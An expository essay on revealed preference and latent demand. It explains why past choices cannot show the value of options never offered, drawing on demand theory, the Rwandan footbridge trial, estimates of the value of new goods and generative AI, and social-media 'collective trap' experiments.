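# Learning preferences from past choices, and the demand for options never offered before

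## What past choices record and which options they leave out

Economists, recommender systems and some AI systems infer what people want from their past choices. Economists estimate demand from purchases. Recommender systems, which pick videos, songs or products for a user, rank items by what that user and similar users have clicked or bought. Some AI systems infer a person's goals from their behaviour to pursue those goals on the person's behalf. All of them rely on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that someone who takes one thing when they could have had another shows which of the two they preferred.

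Learning preferences from past choices is limited because people can choose only among the options they are offered. Many things they might want have never been offered, such as goods that nobody sells, policies that no government has tried, and services that no town has set up. The demand that such an option would meet if someone offered it is called latent demand. Whether records of past choices can reveal latent demand at all, and what a system that learns from those records will conclude when they can't, are open questions.

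### Revealed preference

Paul Samuelson introduced the method in a 1938 article in *Economica* that criticised the concept of utility, the inner satisfaction that earlier economists supposed people to maximise. He argued that once economists had given up utility as a psychological quantity, using it to explain behaviour was circular. Samuelson (1970), in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, caricatured this reasoning. In his caricature, economists said that people maximise their utility and, when asked what utility was, answered that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction, which amounts to saying that "people do what they do".

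Samuelson wanted a theory that facts could refute, so he asked what a maximising consumer could never do. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods in January and a different one in June. If the June basket would have cost less at January's prices, the shopper could have afforded it in January but passed it over. If the January basket would also have cost less at June's prices, the shopper has rejected each basket in favour of the other, and no fixed ranking can account for both purchases. Two observations of prices and quantities are enough to detect this contradiction. Economists call the rule against such reversals the weak axiom of revealed preference. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to longer loops, in which a shopper ranks A over B, B over C and C over A.

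The condition about what the shopper could have had does most of the work. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state it, choosing bundle x reveals a preference for x over y only when y was also available, for instance because it was less expensive. In symbols, if prices on occasion t are pᵗ and the shopper buys xᵗ, the purchase ranks xᵗ above another bundle x when pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·x, where the dot means "multiply each quantity by its price and add up". The inequality needs a price for every good. A good that nobody sells has none, so no bundle containing it can stand on the right-hand side, and the ranking never reaches it. (Economists sometimes get round this by treating the missing good as if it were on sale at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it.)

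Ana has €8 to spend at a lunch counter. On Monday it offers a cheese sandwich at €4, lentil soup at €5 and sushi at €11, and she buys the soup. Her menu, meaning the set of options she could actually choose from, held only the sandwich and the soup, because she could not afford the sushi. Her purchase therefore shows that she ranks soup above the sandwich, but not how she ranks either against sushi. On Tuesday the counter offers soup again and noodles at €7, and she buys the noodles. If her tastes did not change overnight, an economist can now write a utility function for her, in the modern sense of a rule that gives higher numbers to options she ranks higher. The function could assign 3 to noodles, 2 to soup and 1 to the sandwich, or 300, 2 and 1, since her choices fix only the order. The counter has never sold dumplings, so the function fits both purchases whether it assigns dumplings 0,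 2.5 or 1,000.

Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that such a function exists for a finite list of purchases exactly when the list contains no loop of the forbidden kind. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that if any reasonable utility function fits a set of purchases made at ordinary prices, then so does one that is continuous, rises as quantities rise and never bends upward. We therefore cannot tell from the purchases whether the shopper's real preferences have those properties. Passing Afriat's test establishes that a shopper is consistent, but not what the shopper wants.

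Still, an analyst can sometimes predict choices in situations that nobody has observed. Samuelson gives the example of a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs and maximises its profit. If a rise in the price of fertiliser alone always leads the firm to buy more caviar, then a rise in the price of caviar alone must lead it to buy more fertiliser. Samuelson could assert this without having seen the second experiment because the firm chooses all ninety-nine inputs together to maximise profit. But caviar and fertiliser were both on sale throughout, and the same mathematics can't be used to predict demand for a hundredth input that no supplier has yet made.

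To predict whether Ana would buy dumplings, an analyst has to relate them to the things she has bought. Analysts usually do this by comparing features, which are measurable properties of an option, such as its price, its temperature or how long she has to wait for it. The soup and noodles she bought were hot, and the sandwich she passed over was cold. If she passed it over because it was cold, she should be more likely to buy a toasted one. But soup and noodles also both come in a bowl, so two lunches aren't enough to show that temperature was the reason.

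Demand models, recommender systems and reward inference all infer preferences from past choices, allowing for some inconsistency in those choices. In a typical demand model, utility is a weighted sum of features plus a random term, and the analyst looks for the weights that make the observed purchases most probable. In the most common version, the logit model, the probability that someone picks option i from a menu is exp(uᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ) over every option j on that menu, where u is the part of utility explained by the features. Many recommender systems start instead from a large, mostly empty table of users against items. The program fits a short list of numbers to each user and each item, so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products roughly reproduces the clicks or ratings in the filled cells. It then uses the same numbers to score the empty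 cells. In reward inference, which is used in AI, the system observes a person acting, or picking the better of two answers, and assumes that the person more often does what scores higher on some reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. It then searches for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour likely. For pairs of answers, the formula is usually the logit with a menu of two.

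Someone who takes Samuelson strictly could object that nothing is missing from the record. In revealed preference theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes it, choice comes first and a preference ordering is only a formal representation of choice. On this view, Ana has no preference about dumplings until she is offered some. The objection does not rule out latent demand if that is also defined in terms of choice, as what Ana would buy if dumplings were on the board at €6. This definition requires only a hypothetical fact about her behaviour, not an inner quantity of satisfaction. It is less clear whether there is always such a fact before anyone has tasted a dumpling.

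### Five ways for an option to be missing

An option is unprecedented if it was never among the available options in the data used to learn preferences. This depends on the data, not on how long the option has existed. Footbridges are ancient, but a record of journeys in a valley without one contains no choice for or against using a footbridge. Footbridges would no longer be unprecedented if the data also included journeys from a nearby valley where people could use one. Options can be missing from the data in at least five ways.

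1. The option is a new mix of familiar features. A city that has only buses and cars considers a rail line. Nobody there has taken or refused a train, but residents have traded fares against minutes thousands of times.
2. The option has a feature that no past option had. In 1990 no travel agent sold a week in orbit. Holiday bookings held plenty of information about price, distance and sunshine and none about a week of weightlessness.
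3. The option exists only if many people act together. A villager cannot go out and buy a bridge. Every household on the bank may want one, and it is still on no household's menu until a council, a charity or enough of the neighbours pay for it.
4. The option was present but unnoticed. The lunch counter sold a rice bowl all along, on a card behind the till that Ana never saw.
5. Nobody has thought of the option. A sports club in 1890 could have asked its members which games they wanted to play, and no member would have answered basketball, which James Naismith invented the following year.

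The rice bowl is the odd one out. Ana could have had it for the asking, so it was on her menu, and only the other four kinds of option are unprecedented in the strict sense. It looks unprecedented when the data consist of sales, because a till records what people bought and leaves out what lay beside it. In the till's record, a dish that nobody noticed and a dish that nobody cooked both come out as zero. Fuller records bring a different trouble. An analyst with a complete list of what the counter sold that day will count the rice bowl as an option Ana refused, and rank it below the soup. (AI systems that infer rewards from behaviour can make the same mistake.)

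Whether an option is a new mix of familiar features or has a new feature depends on how the analyst describes it. The city's first train is a new mix if the analyst describes it only by its travel time and fare. If the description includes the tunnel it runs through under a bay, the train has a new feature, and the bus passengers' choices contain no information about it. An option can also be of more than one kind, as with a footbridge, which requires joint action but is also a new mix of familiar properties because it is quick, dry and free to use.

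### Counting swimmers

Planners have long said that nobody should judge the need for a bridge by counting the people who swim the river. Viewpoint Vancouver's *A Bridge??* (2017) applied this remark to a pedestrian and cycle bridge over the Rio Cuale, in Mexico. Few people had swum across, but the bridge quickly became crowded day and night. Judging demand by existing use is fairly common in practice. An article on Planetizen, a planning website, criticized a writer who wanted bicycle facilities only where enough people already cycled, because that rule overlooks the trips people would make if conditions improved.

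A lack of recorded demand is evidence that people don't want something only to the extent that demand would have shown up in the record. Suppose a planner watches a river to learn whether a village wants to get across, and starts with a 50% probability that it does. If the river is ankle-deep, a village that wanted to cross would leave it empty on perhaps one day in a hundred, while an uninterested village would leave it empty every day. Seeing the river empty on one day then lowers the probability of demand from 50% to about 1%. If the river is deep and fast, even an eager village might leave it empty on ninety-five days in a hundred, so the same observation lowers the probability only to about 49%.

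Let v be the value to a person of being on the far bank, and c the danger, time and expense of getting there. The person crosses when v is greater than c. For swimmers, v is greater than c even when crossing means a dangerous swim. A bridge brings c close to zero, so anyone who swam in order to get across should use it. The bridge would therefore have at least as many users as there are swimmers. Non-swimmers have shown only that v is less than c when they have to swim, and their v could still be large.

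Suppose two villages of a thousand people each lie beside a river, and ten people in each village swim across it. In the first village, the other 990 have fields, relatives and a clinic on the far side, but fear of drowning keeps them at home. In the second, the other 990 have no reason to cross. The number of swimmers is the same in both villages, but a bridge would carry a thousand people in the first and ten in the second.

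The number of people who already swim across the river is a minimum estimate of demand for a bridge only under certain conditions. People who swim for pleasure may keep swimming after the bridge is built. The value of crossing, v, may also change once the bridge is there, as it did for farmers in Rwanda.

NPR's *The bridges of Rwanda open up new worlds* describes the Mukungwa river valley before the nonprofit Fika built a footbridge there in 2025. Hiring a boat was expensive. Local authorities roped logs together, but floods washed them away. The walk to a narrower crossing took three hours each way. People drowned, and fearful parents took their children out of school. Nearly all of this is choice data. Someone who walks six hours to the far bank and back values the trip at six hours of walking or more. Hardly anyone swam in the river, but a planner who had looked at the detours, the boat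 fares and the logs that people kept replacing would have found a good deal of evidence for a bridge, and far better evidence than a count of swimmers. The bridge was a new option, but people already wanted to cross the river, so their past choices showed some of the demand for it. There was no comparable evidence of demand for basketball in 1890, before the game was invented.

Fika had more than a thousand sites ready for construction and could not build on all of them at once, which made an experiment possible. Brooks, Donovan and Thomas (2025), in *Market Access and Economic Development*, randomised the order of construction, so that villages still waiting for a bridge served as the comparison for villages that had one. According to Fahle, in *An underrated development investment that can double returns*, the trial covered 97 sites, and the researchers surveyed about 10,000 households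 in 290 villages, once before any construction and then in each of three years. By the second year after a bridge went up, households were consuming more, mainly because they bought more at market. Harvests and farm profits rose. Farmers on the more crowded bank became likelier to cross to farm and cultivated more land. A bridge cost about $100,000, and the researchers put the rate of return at 78 to 98 percent. (NPR gives a return of 120 percent. It also reports 40 percent more people coming to the clinic beside the Mukungwa bridge.)

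More farmers also took up cash crops once they had a bridge. A reliable route to market made those crops worth growing, and growing them made the route more valuable to the farmers. Even a careful count of earlier crossings could not have included this part of the demand.

A lack of swimmers does not show that many people would use a bridge. Fika and the Rwandan government chose the sites through an assessment of local population, distance to services, the difficulty of crossing and the alternatives. They had grounds other than swimmers for expecting demand at those sites, and they found it. The Rio Cuale story is even weaker evidence, since people seldom post photographs of an empty bridge. The remark about swimmers is a sound objection to inferring low demand from the number of people who swim across, but it is a very weak argument for building any particular bridge, because it applies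 just as well to the village where 990 people have no reason to cross.

### Two claims

People who make the remark about swimmers tend to treat two claims as one. The first is that past choices don't show how much demand there is for options never offered before, because the record fits high and low demand equally well. The second, stronger claim is that systems that learn from past choices therefore undervalue such options.

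The "therefore" needs its own argument. If the record has no data on an option, the option's true value could be above or below the learner's estimate. The learner must still give the option some value, if only by leaving it off the list, and that is the learner's default value. Whether the default is too low depends on how the learner sets it and how much people would have wanted the option. A planner who enters zero for every unbuilt bridge greatly underestimates demand at the first of the two villages but is nearly right about the second. A planner with the same data who expects a crowd at every river overestimates demand at the second.

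## Latent demand for goods that do not yet exist

A planner who records zero demand for an unbuilt bridge may be slightly or badly wrong. To measure the error, we need to define the correct figure. Economists have had a definition for goods that people buy individually since 1940, when John Hicks worked out how to account for a good in years when nobody could buy it.

### The price at which nobody buys

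Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, describes Hicks's method of treating an absent good as if it were on sale at its reservation price, which is just high enough that no one buys it. Economists can then value the good's arrival as they would any other price cut, in this case from the reservation price to the actual price.

In a hypothetical seaside town with no boat to the island opposite, people would make 100 − 2p trips a week if a boat ran at a fare of p euros. Demand would fall to zero at €50, the reservation price. At €30, people would make 40 trips a week. The keenest passenger would have paid almost €50 and so gains almost €20, while the fortieth gains almost nothing. The average gain is €10 per trip, and the total is €400 a week, or ½ × (50 − 30) × 40. Economists call this total the consumer surplus, which is the difference between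 the most that people would have paid and what they do pay. Without a boat, the town misses out on that €400 every week, and past purchases don't reveal the loss.

Latent demand is therefore always a quantity at a given price. In this town it is 40 trips at €30, 60 at €20 and none at €50, so whether there is latent demand for a boat depends on the fare.

If the boat runs at €30 but has only ten places a week, there is a shortage when 40 people want to go, because 30 of them can't. Hicks's method covers this case too, since a fare of €45 would have cut demand to exactly ten trips, and an absent good is one with a ration of zero. But a shortage produces visible signs of unmet demand, such as queues, waiting lists and ticket resales, which are missing when the boat does not exist.

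Latent demand also differs from a change of taste. Suppose a popular film makes the island famous and demand rises to 140 − 2p. People now want 80 trips at €30, but only 40 of those were latent demand before the film came out. If the boat starts running in the month of the film's release, an analyst who sees 80 tickets sold will have trouble telling how much of that demand existed before the film.

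### What a new breakfast cereal was worth

Hausman applied Hicks's method to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. The company already sold plain and honey-nut Cheerios, so a third kind might have added almost nothing. The data came from supermarket tills in seven US metropolitan areas over 137 weeks, from January 1990 to August 1992. Promotions and coupons changed prices during that time, so Hausman could see how sales responded.

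The model had three levels, which estimated total cereal purchases, the division of spending among adult, children's and family cereals, and the choice of brand within the family group. At the last level Hausman put almost no restriction on how readily shoppers switched between any two brands, so the estimates could have shown that apple-cinnamon was a near-copy of honey-nut, but they did not. Extending the demand curve upwards until sales reached zero gave a reservation price of $7.14 a pound, about twice the average price of $3.48. The consumer surplus came to $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per American. The figure fell to $66.8 million when Hausman accounted for General Mills being able to charge more for its other Cheerios, because some of the customers who left over the higher prices would switch to the new brand.

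No store in the data charged close to $7.14, so the estimate depends on the shape of the demand curve at prices nobody had observed. That shape can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the island boat has charged fares between €25 and €35. The formula 100 − 2p gives 50 trips at the lowest fare and 30 at the highest. Another formula, 40 × (30/p)^1.5, gives about 53 and 32, and the two agree exactly at €30. Few analysts could tell them apart using one season of noisy sales data. But under the second formula a few people would still sail at any fare, and the surplus at €30 is €2,400 a week, compared with €400 under the first.

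Hausman ran into the same problem. A popular model with an infinite reservation price gave a value for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios about three times higher. Hausman rejected that model because it treats all cereals as equally good substitutes for one another, so Shredded Wheat would be as close a substitute for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios as Honey-Nut Cheerios are. He also calculated a lower bound on the reservation price by drawing a tangent to the demand curve at the actual price. If the curve flattens as sales grow, as demand curves usually do, the true reservation price is above the price at which the tangent reaches zero sales. This lower bound was between $5.55 and $5.94, which still implies considerable consumer surplus.

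In a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, the Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan praised the flexible treatment of brands but objected to how Hausman had separated the effect of price from everything else. Stores may raise the price of a cereal because it is popular that month. High prices and high sales then go together, and shoppers look less sensitive to price than they are. Hausman tried to solve this problem by using price movements in other cities. If a cereal gets cheaper in Chicago and Boston at once, it has probably become cheaper to make. Bresnahan replied that a national advertising campaign or a fad would also move prices in both cities at once. In that case, the estimated demand curve is too steep and the estimated surplus is too large.

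Bresnahan's other objection suggests that the estimate may be too low. Hausman assumed that Kellogg and other rivals would leave their prices alone after the launch, but a new competitor usually pushes rivals' prices down, which is a further gain to shoppers. Bresnahan concluded that the value of the new cereal was still a puzzle. The $78.1 million is best read as a careful estimate that could be much too high or much too low.

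For latent demand, the timing matters more than any of this. Every sale in the data took place after the launch. Hausman gave each brand its own term in the equations because it was hard to see how to describe Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios by its attributes, and a brand that nobody has bought has no such term. The same method applied to the same tills in 1988 would have had nothing to say about apple-cinnamon. (Models that describe goods by their features can at least attempt a forecast.)

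We also can't assume that the surplus from Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios already existed as latent demand in 1988. Cereal companies spent $20–40 million on advertising and promotion in a new brand's first year, and this may have created some of the demand. Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios was also one of the successes. Companies launched about 190 cereal brands between 1980 and 1992, and had withdrawn more than 95 of them by the time Hausman wrote. A forecaster who assumed that each of those brands would be worth as much as Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios would have been far too optimistic.

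### Goods that never arrive

Economists usually measure the harm done by a tax by looking at the purchases it discourages. If a 10% tax raises the boat fare from €30 to €33, people make 34 trips a week instead of 40. The six lost trips were each worth at most €3 more than the €30 fare, and €1.50 more on average, so the loss on them is only €9 a week. The other passengers pay more too, but that money goes to the government. If the operator instead never starts the service because of the tax, passengers lose the whole €400.

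Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, argued that economists neglect this larger loss because they usually model the set of goods as fixed. The French engineer Jules Dupuit had set out the basic idea in 1844 while trying to decide which bridges were worth building.

Romer imagined a developing country that combines its own labour with many kinds of imported equipment. A foreign supplier must pay a fixed cost before selling anything there, such as the cost of setting up a repair and spare-parts network for front-end loaders. If the government introduces a surprise tariff after suppliers have paid these costs, they all stay but sell less. If suppliers expect the tariff, those that would only just have covered their fixed costs stay away. In Romer's example, a tariff at rate t costs the country a fraction t² of its national income in the first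 case and 2t − 2t³ + t⁴ in the second.

| Tariff | Income lost if every good stays available | Income lost if suppliers can stay away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19.81% |
| 25% | 6.25% | about 47% |

Romer called this an example and not a general proof. He set the key parameter at 0.5 partly to keep the algebra simple, and acknowledged that this makes both losses look too large. The model also leaves out how much some kinds of equipment depend on others, which may make the losses look too small. The 19.81% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the cost of a real tariff. The example does show that the loss from missing goods can be many times larger than the loss from buying a little less of existing ones.

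Romer thought that perhaps the great majority of possible goods would not be worth introducing. His example was a 360-kilobyte floppy disk. The number of different strings of bits that fit on one has more than 800,000 digits. Nearly all of those strings are useless as computer programs, a tiny fraction would do wonderful things, and nobody will ever have time to try more than a very small share of them.

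Some goods are never offered even though they are worth more than they cost. Suppose each passenger costs the boat operator €10, and the crew and mooring cost €1,000 a week however many people sail. At the most profitable fare, €30, the operator takes in €1,200 and spends €400 on the passengers. The remaining €800 is €200 less than the crew and mooring cost, so no boat runs. Yet the service would be worth running, because that €800 plus the passengers' €400 of surplus exceeds the €1,000 fixed cost. If the town had twice as many people with the same tastes, the operator would have €1,600 left and the boat would sail, so whether any one resident can visit the island depends on how many others want to go.

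According to Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Joel Waldfogel argues that when fixed costs are large and tastes differ between groups, products go to the large groups, and what he calls "preference minorities" go without. Marginal Revolution's 2007 review of Waldfogel's book *The Tyranny of the Market* gives the example of a Samuel Beckett play, which may find an audience in New York on a given night but not in Topeka, Kansas, where nobody will hire a cast to perform for five people.

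Radio markets provide evidence of latent demand. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 2003) compared 247 US radio markets and found that larger markets had more stations and that people in them were more likely to listen. Black and white listeners had sharply different tastes, as did Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners. Listeners gained a lot from having more people of their own group in the market, and much less from having more people of another group.

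If a smaller group has fewer radio stations, that does not by itself show that the market is biased. Serving fewer people at the same fixed cost brings less total benefit, so even a planner who cared equally about everyone would give small groups less variety. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) therefore estimates how much weight a planner would have to put on each group to choose the stations the market produced. The weight on white listeners was two to three times the weight on Black listeners, so the gap in radio was larger than fixed costs alone would justify.

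Critics have mostly disputed how bad this is. The Independent Institute's *Waldfogel's "Tyranny of the Market"* accepts that a good may not be made even though some people would pay more than its marginal cost, but calls the word "tyranny" overstated. A critique on Marginal Revolution called Waldfogel too pessimistic about markets and pointed to satellite radio, which can reach scattered listeners. Neither objection changes the listening records, in which Spanish speakers in a town with no Spanish-language station appear as people who listen to English-language radio or to nothing. Where fixed costs are high, choice data will tend to omit the preferences of people whose tastes are uncommon where they live.

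### What people would take to give up generative AI

Hardly anyone had used a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT before its release in November 2022, and many people now use one for free. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of the chatbots' value. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an early estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in roughly $7 billion of US revenue from it that year.

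In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,500 US users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, picked at random. The share of people who refused each amount traces a demand curve, and the area under it, up to $500, gives the average value of a month's access.

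That average rose from $98 in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. Multiplying it by twelve months and by the estimated number of users (99 million in 2025 and 115 million in 2026) gives a yearly surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, but the total grew because more people were using the tools.

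Users valued their tools very differently, which the averages don't show. In March 2026 half of the users would have given up their tools for a month for about $11.40, while 12% turned down even $500. Since the calculation counts nothing above $500, the total may be too low. It may also be too high, because nobody had to give up their chatbot, and people don't always do what they say they would in a survey.

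As with the cereal, these are values for a good that people already have. They don't measure the latent demand for chatbots in, say, 2021. Since then, the tools have improved and people have found uses for them. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median user would have given them up for a month for $0.52. People also usually ask for more to part with something they own than they would have paid to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably asked about giving up the tools, since their respondents already had them, but a person in 2021 would have been deciding how much to pay to get them.

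Another complication is that the question is about each user stopping alone. Someone whose colleagues all keep their chatbots may want a large payment to work without one, even if it would matter much less if the whole office stopped.

### Options that nobody can choose alone

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this difference for TikTok and Instagram through experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 students at US colleges. The students first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told them that a computer might later draw a random offer, which they would receive only if their earlier answers implied they would accept it.

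The researchers then described a larger scheme, which they would carry out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. They asked how much a student would want to be paid to deactivate if all the other participants had been asked to do so too. Finally, they asked about a scheme in which every participant, including the student answering, would deactivate together. Students could ask to be paid for this or offer to pay to make it happen.

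| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted when others get an offer to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Payment offered for everyone to quit together | $24 | $6 |

The average user would have to be paid $55 to quit TikTok alone, but would pay $24 to have everyone on campus quit. These answers are consistent. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, then using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24, and quitting alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. A student who can only choose for themselves therefore keeps the app.

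*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, among students who did not use the platforms, 83% would pay something for a campus-wide break from TikTok and 56% for one from Instagram. Users who wanted a collective break most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

Students' enjoyment of voting against big technology companies does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, the average user still wanted to be paid to give them up, even when everyone else would too. Doubt about whether the scheme would really happen does not seem to explain the result either. Instagram users put the chance at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence.

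The size of the effect is less certain. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually tired of social media. The answers also depend on the question. While 60% of TikTok users would pay for a collective four-week break, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, fewer would pay for the break (46%) than said they would prefer a world without Instagram (57%).

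Even so, usage data could mislead an analyst. A student can choose only between using TikTok and being one of the few who don't. No student can choose a campus where nobody uses it, just as no villager can choose to have a bridge. Opening the app therefore shows only that the student prefers using it to being left out. An analyst who takes the hours spent on TikTok as evidence that students are glad it exists is comparing it with an option they never had, and is wrong about the average user in this experiment, who would prefer a campus without it. The error can even grow with the harm, because the more unpleasant it is to be left out, the more students will use the app and the more they will want to be paid to quit alone.

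Companies can profit when people buy a product to avoid the embarrassment of not having it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles and those from other iPhones in blue. If teenagers buy iPhones to avoid a green bubble, each sale looks like evidence that they like the iPhone, though some of them might have been happier if every phone's messages were the same colour.

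## Why choice data leave the value of a missing option open

Past choices alone can't show whether a person gives a high or low rank to an option nobody was offered, such as a campus without TikTok. The argument has three premises.

1. A purchase ranks what a person bought only against the other things on that person's menu at the time.
2. The missing good was on no menu, so nothing that people bought or passed over contained any of it.
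3. The analyst assumes that each person has a stable ranking and that more of a good never makes a bundle worse, and assumes nothing else about tastes.

If these premises hold, two rankings that agree about every bundle without the new good fit past choices equally well, no matter how much they disagree about bundles that contain it. The premises about menus only define revealed preference and an unprecedented option, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to know or assume something more about people's tastes.

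### Adding one term to the utility function

Let x stand for the quantities of all the goods on sale and z for the quantity of the new one. Suppose a utility function u(x) explains every past purchase, which means that on each occasion the buyer could afford nothing with a higher score than what they bought. Now try a different function, u(x) + cz, where c is any number from zero upwards. On every past occasion z was 0, so cz was 0 too, and every bundle on every menu keeps the score it had before. The same bundle comes out on top each time. The new function explains the purchases exactly as well as the old one, whether c is 0 or 1,000. (A similar result holds for the reward functions that AI systems infer from behaviour.)

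We can turn c into an amount of money. Suppose the buyer has m euros, and let V(m) be the highest score they can reach by spending m on the existing goods at today's prices. The most they would pay for one unit of the new good is the amount w at which they are equally well off with it and without it:

V(m − w) + c = V(m)

Willingness to pay, w, is 0 when c is 0 and rises with c until it equals the buyer's whole income, m, when c reaches V(m) − V(0). The record of past choices is therefore consistent with any willingness to pay from 0 to m.

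Ben and Carla live in the seaside town that has no boat to the island. Each has €100 a month for treats and spends it on fine cheese and chocolate, which both cost €5 per 100 grams. Both score a bundle by the square root of cheese times chocolate, in hundreds of grams, so each buys a kilo of cheese and a kilo of chocolate and scores 10. At these prices, each euro spent adds 0.1 to the score. Under this scoring rule, both spend half their money on each good whatever the prices, so their receipts are identical every month. If chocolate doubles in price, for example, both buy half as much chocolate and the same amount of cheese.

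Then a boat starts to run at €30 a trip, and neither would want to go more than once a month. A trip is worth €5 to Ben, whose c is 0.5, and €60 to Carla, whose c is 6. Ben stays at home, while Carla buys a ticket and cuts her spending on cheese and chocolate to €70. Before the launch, no analyst could have told from the receipts which of them would go. An analyst who guessed that a trip was worth €40 to each would have overestimated its value to Ben and underestimated its value to Carla.

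More receipts would not have narrowed the range of possible values for a boat trip. Even with enough price changes to predict exactly how much cheese and chocolate Ben and Carla would buy at any prices, the analyst would still have a range of €0 to €100 for each of them. Carla is very unlikely to give up all her treats for one boat trip, but that judgment comes from general knowledge about boats and people, not from the receipts.

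Using probabilities does not solve the problem. Ben's receipts are equally likely whether c is 0.5 or 6, so they do not change the odds between those two values. They would change the odds if the analyst already believed that chocolate lovers tend to enjoy boats, but that belief would have to come from other evidence.

Economists say that data identify a quantity if the data and the stated assumptions together determine its value, and partly identify it if they determine only a range. Collecting more receipts of the same kind would not remove the range for the boat trip, because sampling error does not cause it. Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934 put bounds on the slope of a line through badly measured data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) dates the systematic study of such ranges to work that Charles Manski began in 1989.

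### Testing purchases for contradictions

The proof assumed that some utility function explains the purchases, which economists can test. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) showed how to test whether purchases are consistent with utility maximisation, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand without assuming a formula for the utility function.

The test uses the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). We infer from each purchase that the shopper ranks the chosen bundle at least as high as any that cost no more at the time, and these rankings can link into a chain. GARP requires that if a chain leads from bundle xⁱ down to bundle xʲ, then xʲ cost no more than xⁱ at the prices pʲ when the shopper bought xʲ, or pʲ·xʲ ≤ pʲ·xⁱ. Otherwise, the shopper paid extra for xʲ although the other purchases imply it ranks no higher than the cheaper xⁱ.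 Unlike Houthakker's rule against loops, GARP allows ties, so a shopper may buy two different bundles at the same prices without violating it.

Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, gives two purchases that violate Samuelson's weak axiom. In terms of fruit, suppose pears cost €1 and plums €2 one week, and a shopper buys one pear and two plums for €5. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two pears and one plum, again for €5. The purchases contradict each other because in each week the other week's basket would have cost only €4.

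Afriat's theorem, in the form that Varian uses, states that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when an analyst can find a score Uⁱ and a positive number λⁱ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases i and j,

Uⁱ ≤ Uʲ + λʲ pʲ·(xⁱ − xʲ)

λʲ is roughly the value of an extra euro on occasion j. The inequality limits how much better one bundle can be than another, given the difference in their costs. With these numbers, the analyst can define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest value of Uʲ + λʲ pʲ·(x − xʲ) over all the purchases j.

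Like Samuelson's inequality, this formula requires a price for every good, so an analyst who wants it to cover boat trips has to add a term for them by hand. Ben's and Carla's choices both satisfy GARP, and would continue to satisfy it as long as no boat was offered.

### Goods that people bought but nobody recorded

An analyst often sees only part of what a shopper buys. Varian found in 1988 that utility maximisation implies almost nothing about that part.

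Suppose the fruit shopper also bought one coffee in the first week and two in the second, and the analyst does not know what coffee cost. If a coffee cost q euros in the first week, the full basket that week cost 5 + q euros, and the second week's full basket would have cost 4 + 2q euros at the same prices. If q was 1.50, these come to €6.50 and €7, so the shopper could not have afforded the second basket in the first week and therefore did not reject it. The contradiction disappears for any q above 1.

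Varian proved that if the quantity of the hidden good was different on every occasion, some set of prices for it makes any purchases of the other goods consistent with maximisation. The proof makes the hidden good so expensive that spending on it "swamps" spending on everything else. Baskets then rank by how much of the hidden good they contain, and such a ranking can't contain a loop. GARP only constrains purchases made on occasions when the hidden quantity was the same. If the analyst knows the hidden good's prices but not its quantities, there is no constraint, and the analyst can rank the purchases in any order.

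An upper limit on hidden spending restores the constraints. If the shopper cannot have spent more than 80 cents on coffee in the first week, q is below €1 and the two weeks contradict each other again. Varian wrote the general test as a set of linear inequalities that a computer can check. The smallest limit at which they have a solution, €1 for the fruit shopper, is the amount of hidden spending needed to make the visible purchases consistent.

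Varian was writing about goods that people buy, or plan to buy, without leaving a full record, such as their future consumption. If nobody has ever sold a good, the analyst knows that its quantity was zero on every occasion. By the same reasoning as in Varian's proof, all the occasions then belong to one group with the same hidden quantity, so purchases of everything else have to satisfy GARP on their own. A boat that has never run therefore can't explain the fruit shopper's contradictory choices. Unlike hidden goods, missing goods leave the theory of the rational consumer as testable as it was.

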